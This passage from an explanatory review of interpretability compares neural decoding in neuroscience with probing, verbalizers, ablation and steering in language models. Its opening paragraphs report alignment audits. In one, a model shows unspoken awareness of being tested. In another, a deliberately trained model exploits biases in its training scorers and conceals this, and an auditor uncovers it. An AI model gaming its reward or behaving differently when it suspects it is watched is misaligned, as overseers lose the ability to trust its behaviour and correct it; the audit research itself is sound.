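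They had better evidence from questions that the text does not settle. They searched the descriptions for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. Such signs appeared in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of them conversations about designing tests. They appeared in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Rewriting the test prompts to look more realistic left the rate the same or lowered it. A verbalizer could also have recovered the test-like wording and drawn its own conclusion, and a change of wording would affect that too. A text-only copy of the verbalizer, asked to describe the same passages, would help to separate the two explanations. (This objection is an inference from the design.)

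The question of shared knowledge comes up again in an audit of a deliberately misaligned model. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed biases in the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model learned to exploit these biases and to hide this. The verbalizer's training texts never mentioned the study, yet its descriptions sometimes named it. With these descriptions, an automated auditor could find the cause of the behaviour without access to the model's training data.

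However, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, the verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had learned about the study too. It might have contributed the knowledge itself, as in Li and colleagues' last experiment. Applying it to hidden states from the original Haiku 3.5 would test this, since mentions of the study there could not come from the target. A verbalizer for a later layer often described individual biases but did not mention the scoring system behind them, which suggests that the hidden states mattered. Earlier work had also located features for those biases at the earlier layer and not at later ones. For an auditor, the source may matter little, because the knowledge came from the misaligned model's weights either way. The source does matter for the claim that the model was thinking about the study at that moment.

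### Controls for a decoder with prior knowledge

| Control | What a high score under the control reveals | What the control can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in place of the activity | The decoder can score well from its prior alone | A decoder that fails on noise only because noise is unfamiliar |
| Activity from another input | Plausible, generic output is enough | Answers that the decoder worked out from the recovered input |
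| The text alone | The answer follows from the input and general knowledge | Knowledge that the verbalizer has and the text-only model lacks |
| Facts that only the verbalizer knows | The verbalizer supplies its own knowledge | Guesses that happen to agree with the target's knowledge |

*The last column is an inference, not a published classification.*

Of these controls, noise transfers least well to language models. Brain recordings already contain noise, but a random vector is a hidden state that no text would produce, and a verbalizer may respond to it with nonsense. Real hidden states will then seem informative by comparison, even if they supply only the topic. Using hidden states from another prompt avoids this problem, but the two prompts should be similar. If one is about giraffes and the other about airplanes, a decoder that recovers only the topic will easily beat the control.

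The comparison model in a text-only control should have the same knowledge as the verbalizer, get the same question and have enough tokens to answer it. Li and colleagues counted only answers that appeared in the first 20 tokens, which may have lowered the score of their wordier text-only model. If anything, this limit favored the verbalizers.

Facts planted only in the target provide a positive test as well as a control. Neither the text nor the verbalizer can supply the answer, so above-chance accuracy has to come from the hidden states. Failure is harder to interpret, because the target may have learned a fact without representing it when it processes a name, or the verbalizer may be unable to express it. Planted facts are also simpler than most of what researchers want to learn about a model, so a verbalizer that recovers secret words may still describe the model's motives incorrectly.

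Unlike a probe, a verbalizer that passes can answer a question for which nobody has labelled examples. A probe for secret words would need training examples for every candidate word. A verbalizer can also raise a possibility the researcher had not thought of. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it had represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a cause and found faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. The training data thus confirmed the hypothesis independently of the verbalizer.

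Anthropic has used such descriptions in its pre-deployment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the descriptions as a convenient source of hypotheses to test with other methods. In future audits, they also plan to check whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so.

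## Information the system uses

Planted facts can prove that a verbalizer got its answer from the target's hidden states, but the target may not use that information when it writes its own text. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they decode a variable from a brain area, since the brain may not use that variable. Many of them deal with this by assuming that if information can be decoded from patterns of neural activity, this is strong evidence about what those patterns represent. Ritchie and colleagues named this assumption the *decoder's dictum*. In their sense, activity represents something only if it carries the information and plays a role in the brain because it carries it.

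### The case for the dictum

Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind the dictum in five steps:

1. If a decoder can tell two conditions apart from the activity, the activity carries information about them.
2. If the brain represents something in the joint activity of many neurons, some procedure must be able to decode it, because other parts of the brain have to.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format the rest of the brain can use.
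4. A linear classifier is a fair stand-in for the brain's own readout, since a neuron also takes a weighted sum of its inputs.
5. So when a linear classifier succeeds, the information is there in a usable format, and the activity probably represents it.

They attack the fourth step. Defenders of the dictum already reject nonlinear decoders as too powerful, but Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear ones are "informationally greedy" too. A linear classifier uses any difference between the conditions that a weighted sum can pick up, whether or not the brain uses it.

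Their main example is the orientation of stripes. Neurons in V1 that prefer similar orientations sit together in columns about 2 mm apart in humans, and a typical fMRI voxel is more than 2 mm wide. The voxels are too coarse to show the pattern of columns directly, yet linear decoders like Kamitani and Tong's succeed. This may be because each voxel samples slightly more of some columns than of others, because V1 has a coarse bias tied to its map of the visual field, or because the edges of the striped patch evoke different activity at different orientations. V1 does represent orientation, so the dictum gives the right answer here, but the decoders may be picking up something other than that representation.

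Decoding accuracy is misleading about which visual area is more selective for the direction of motion. Decoders read direction better from V1 than from V5/MT+, although most neurons in V5/MT+ encode direction and fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion. A later study found a directional bias in the fMRI responses of V1 to V3 that was absent from V5/MT+, which appears to explain why decoding was better from V1.

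Both examples depend partly on the coarseness of fMRI, and a language model has no voxels. The greed of linear classifiers carries over, however. A linear probe for truth can rely on the length of the statements, for instance, even if the model never does. (This comparison is an inference, not a published result.)

### Replies that appeal to accuracy or behaviour

Ritchie and colleagues answer the objection that no working scientist believes the dictum by quoting prominent studies and reviews, one of which defines explicit representation as linear decodability. They also acknowledge exceptions, such as studies that use decoding from V1 only as evidence that attention affects early visual processing.

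Another reply restricts the dictum to the area with the best decoding. For motion, that area would be V1.

The most promising reply is to relate decoding to behaviour. In one fMRI study, people judged the shapes of objects. The researchers could decode shape category from early visual areas whether or not the person answered correctly. They could decode it from the lateral occipital cortex, a later area, only on correct trials, which suggests that this area's information guides the answers.

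Ritchie and colleagues count this as valuable evidence but still not enough. Activity in an early area can correlate with behaviour even if later areas must convert its information into another format before anything can act on it. V1 activity, for example, has predicted whether people perceive a visual illusion, and they attribute this to V1's influence on later processing. The objection works better against claims about what V1 represents than against the weaker claim that the brain uses V1's information, since an influence on later processing is a kind of use. (This distinction is an inference.)

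One proposed way to test whether the brain uses the information a decoder finds is to predict behaviour with a psychological model of how people use that information. Under one such model, people decide faster when the evidence is further from the boundary between two categories. Two studies of object recognition found that people responded faster when their brain activity patterns lay further from a linear classifier's boundary. Another study compared the similarities among activity patterns with people's judgements of how similar the pictured things were. The patterns that matched these judgements varied mainly along a single dimension, from inanimate to animate.

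These tests are harder to pass than a test of accuracy, because the arrangement of activity must match behaviour in detail. But a blurred picture of a cat probably gives weaker evidence at every stage of vision, so even an area that plays no part in the decision could show the relation between distance and speed. This objection is an inference. Ritchie and colleagues say that the existing results suggest a direction for research but do not settle what any area represents.

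### Stimulus and choice on the same trial

A stricter behavioural test is whether the information a neuron carries about the stimulus on a given trial is also information about the animal's choice on that trial. Suppose a monkey sees cats and dogs equally often. Two neurons each signal "cat" or "dog" correctly on 80% of trials, with independent errors, and the monkey's choice always follows neuron 1.

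| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the stimulus | 80% | 80% |
| Agrees with the choice | 100% | 68% |
| Agrees with the choice when wrong about the stimulus | 100% | 20% |

Neuron 2 predicts both the stimulus and the choice better than chance, although the monkey never uses it. It predicts the choice only because its activity and the choice both depend on the stimulus. The last row distinguishes the two neurons, since the monkey repeats neuron 1's errors but not neuron 2's.

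In 2017, the neuroscientist Stefano Panzeri and colleagues proposed *intersection information* to measure the information a system uses. *MINT*, a toolbox for analysing neural recordings, defines it as the part of the neural information that is about both stimulus and choice, and applies it to neurons in mouse auditory cortex during a tone discrimination task. *Stimulus information guides the emergence of behavior-related signals in primary somatosensory cortex* calculates it as the smaller of two quantities. One is the information about the choice that the stimulus and the neural response share, and the other is the information about the stimulus that the choice and the response share.

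By this definition neuron 1 has 0.28 bits of intersection information and neuron 2 has 0.10. The unused neuron scores lower, but not zero, so a positive value doesn't prove that the animal uses a neuron. (This is a calculation from the definition, not a published result.)

The test is hard to carry over to language models, because a prompt always produces the same hidden state and the same probabilities for the next token. A researcher could compare different prompts with the same correct answer and ask whether the model and the probe fail on the same ones. But some prompts are simply harder, and both could fail on those for unrelated reasons. Changing the hidden state and watching the output avoids this problem. (This too is an inference.)

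### A property the task does not need

Early work on language networks showed why such interventions were necessary. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some of the networks only on the roughly 70,000 sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They trained others on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses, then probed both groups for the tense of new sentences.

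With one common design, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% for the networks trained only on the past tense and 82.9% for the others, compared with 50% for guessing. The results were similar for singular and plural subjects and objects.

Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word embeddings. When networks of the same design started from random embeddings and trained on the full dataset, probing accuracy for tense fell from 82% to 61%. Even then, probes did about equally well whether or not tense could help with the task. In another test, the task depended only on the first letter of a string, and the researchers inserted a "c" at random into half the strings. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, and more easily in larger networks, so networks with spare capacity evidently keep some information they don't need for the task.

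### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by removing a property from BERT's last hidden states and measuring how well the model still predicted words. They

1. trained a linear classifier to predict the property;
2. erased the directions that the classifier relied on;
3. trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated both steps until a classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label;
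4. passed the altered states to BERT's word-prediction layer;
5. compared the result with the effect of erasing equally many random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
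| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

*Word prediction was about 94% correct before any removal.*

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing this information did no harm when BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, removing the information lowered BERT's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions, so the model may use phrase boundaries a little when it has to rely on context.

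The method's weakness is that it also removes a lot of other information. To remove the 45 tags from BERT's 768-dimensional hidden states, it erased 585 directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two methods that remove less. Mean projection erases one direction per tag, the one from the average state for that tag to the average state for all the others. LEACE, a related method, provably removes all linearly readable information about the property.

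| Removal method | Part of speech removed | Random control | Grammatical relation removed | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.6% | 4.9% | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 65.4% | 93.9% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 71.0% | 94.0% | 86.8% | 93.7% |

*Word-prediction accuracy; part of speech has 45 tags.*

With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for both properties, so the rerun gives no evidence that BERT uses either. The gentler methods do give such evidence, but part of speech appears less important with them, with a loss of 23 to 29 points instead of about 80.

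All three methods target information that a linear probe can read. A later nonlinear layer might still recover a property from what remains, just as it can compute an exclusive-or that no such probe can read. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) therefore scores interventions on completeness (whether they fully remove the targeted property) and selectivity (whether they leave other properties alone). It finds removal less reliable than counterfactual interventions, which change the property's value, for example from singular to plural.

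### Ablating and steering current models

Newer studies test which parts of a probe's direction affect the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer falsely. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. They ranked its 16,384 features in two ways: by how closely each feature aligned with the probe's weights, and by how strongly small changes to it affected the model's choice between "True" and "False".

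Only 2 of the top 16 features were on both lists. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both changed the model's answer for 13% of statements. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed the answer for 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed it for 1%. Removing the probe-only features affected the probe's output much more than removing the shared ones did.

The difference was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, at 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. The shared features also had an advantage because the researchers had selected them partly for their effect on the answer. To test whether the probe helped to find the shared features, the right comparison would be with features that rank high on sensitivity alone. This objection is an inference from the design. Removing the shared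 features also did not make the model honest. It changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True".

Steering adds a direction to the hidden state instead of removing one. When it works, as it did with Othello-GPT's board, it is good evidence that the model uses the representation. Failed steering is harder to interpret. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, show that a small step v changes the total probability of the words that express a concept by approximately

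σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv).

Here J converts a step in the hidden state into changes in every token's score, and r is 1 for the concept's tokens and 0 for the rest. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The first factor, which they call capacity, is how much the step changes the scores. The second, responsiveness, depends on how likely the concept's tokens already are. The third, alignment, is how well the changes favour those tokens over others.

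The second factor equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the current probability of the concept's tokens. This factor is 0.5 when P is 50% and 0.01 when P is 0.01%. The same direction can therefore have one-fiftieth of the effect in a context where the concept's words would be out of place, even if the other two factors are unchanged.

Across four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect. The models' outputs were sensitive mainly to a small subspace, equivalent to a median of 23 to 47 directions, which changed with the context. A linear probe's direction had only 38% more capacity than a random one. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the sensitive directions, median steering performance improved by 17 to 118%, depending on the model, while concept-detection accuracy fell by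 only 3%.

Many directions can thus detect a concept about equally well without having the same effect on the output. One reason may be that a probe also puts weight on entries that merely cancel irrelevant variation, like the second voxel in Kriegeskorte and Douglas's example. Pushing the hidden state along those weights could do little even if the model uses the concept. (This explanation is an inference.)

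### A cause that ablation misses

Ablation can also miss a component that the system uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B. The output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1.

| Intervention | Y when X = 0 | Y when X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 0 | 1 |
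| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 1 |

A probe can read X perfectly from either node, A or B, and either one is enough to produce the output. Ablating only one therefore changes nothing, so a researcher who ablates one node at a time would conclude that the network uses neither.

Many researchers instead look for a small set of components that reproduces the behaviour when they set everything else to 0. Here A alone, B alone and the pair all pass this test. Preferring the smallest set rules out the pair, which is the correct description, and gives no way to choose between A and B.

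Setting A to 1 when X is 0 resolves the question, since the output changes to 1. The same test works for B. But turning components on is not a better test in general. If Y were 1 only when A *and* B are both 1, ablating either node would reveal its role, and turning on one node when X is 0 would do nothing. A researcher who doesn't know how the pathways combine needs both tests. (The case of "and" is an inference, not part of the published example.)

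Real networks behave this way too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites ablations in language models that fail to change behaviour because redundant pathways compensate. The problem is smallest at the last hidden state, where Elazar and colleagues intervened, because everything that affects the next prediction passes through that one vector. At a middle layer, the hidden states of other tokens may hold copies of whatever a researcher removes from one of them. (This comparison is an inference from the architecture.)

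### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Turning A on is a simple *interchange intervention*, in which a researcher runs a network on two inputs and copies part of its internal state from one run into the other. To test whether a network implements a particular algorithm, researchers pick a variable in the algorithm, look for the part of the network that should hold it, and check whether copying that part's state changes the output as the algorithm predicts. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of interventions in which the output matches the algorithm's prediction.

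A variable rarely corresponds to single entries of a hidden state. Researchers therefore train an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites the state in new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates and then apply the reverse function. The usual map is a rotation, which is linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that a perfect alignment exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

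- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer.
- At every layer, some hidden state produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

In outline, a flexible enough map can identify the input from the hidden state, calculate the algorithm's variable, and put the result in a coordinate. After the swap, the reverse map can return a hidden state that produces whatever output the algorithm requires. The map then does the computing that the researcher attributes to the network. The same problem arises when an unlimited decoder recognizes objects from the retina. The second assumption is that each input has a unique hidden state, which Nikolaou and colleagues proved for transformers.

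The experiments show that researchers can find such maps in practice, even for networks that fail the fifth assumption. In one task, a small network judged whether two pairs of vectors were alike, meaning that the vectors matched in both pairs or in neither. Accuracy dropped sharply in the third layer with a rotation, but was nearly perfect in every layer with a nonlinear map. The nonlinear map also gave over 80% accuracy in a network with random weights.

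The other task used Pythia models and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's variable was the order of the names. Nonlinear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with randomly initialized models of every size, including sizes that never learn the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's progress during training.

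The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that it works on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names not used in training, accuracy was low. Even nonlinear maps stayed near 50% for an algorithm that copies the first vector before comparing it with the second, probably because the maps were too small. Tests on unseen conditions and comparisons with random networks are therefore as important for alignment maps as for probes.

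Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Researchers usually keep the map linear, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known example of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly. But the onion representations in small recurrent networks show that a linear map can still miss real structure.

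Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that a linear map can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one of the paper's examples, the gender of a sentence's subject seems to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

A hidden state with two entries shows how this could happen. Suppose the first entry is 1 for a male subject and −1 for a female one, and no later layer reads it. The second entry determines the verb but is 0 in all the researcher's sentences. The states are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A rotation can make the diagonal direction (1, 1) into a coordinate. Swapping that coordinate from the female state into the male one gives (0, −1). The second entry has moved, so the verb may change, and the swap seems to show that gender controls it. Swapping the first entry alone would have changed nothing.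 (The example is invented.)

### Interventions in brains and in models

| Operation | In a brain | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a trial with and without the intervention | Only approximately, because activity varies between trials | Exactly |
| Remove one direction from the population activity | Requires control over every neuron that contributes to it | A projection |
| Copy in the activity from another input | Requires setting every neuron to a chosen rate | A replacement of one vector by another |
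| Block two pathways together | Requires finding and reaching both | Any combination, at the cost of another run |

*The comparison is an inference, not a published classification.*

Neuroscientists can silence or stimulate neurons with drugs, electrodes or light, but these methods usually affect many cells at once or only a small part of a population. This is one reason neuroscientists rely heavily on correlations with behaviour. In a noiseless language model, almost any change to the activations has some effect, so it is more useful to compare the size of the effect with that of a random change of the same length.

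Redundancy remains a problem even with full access, because the number of possible combinations to ablate grows so quickly. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so ablating them one at a time takes 1,024 runs per prompt, and ablating every pair takes 523,776. All of these runs could miss a variable that has three redundant copies in different heads.
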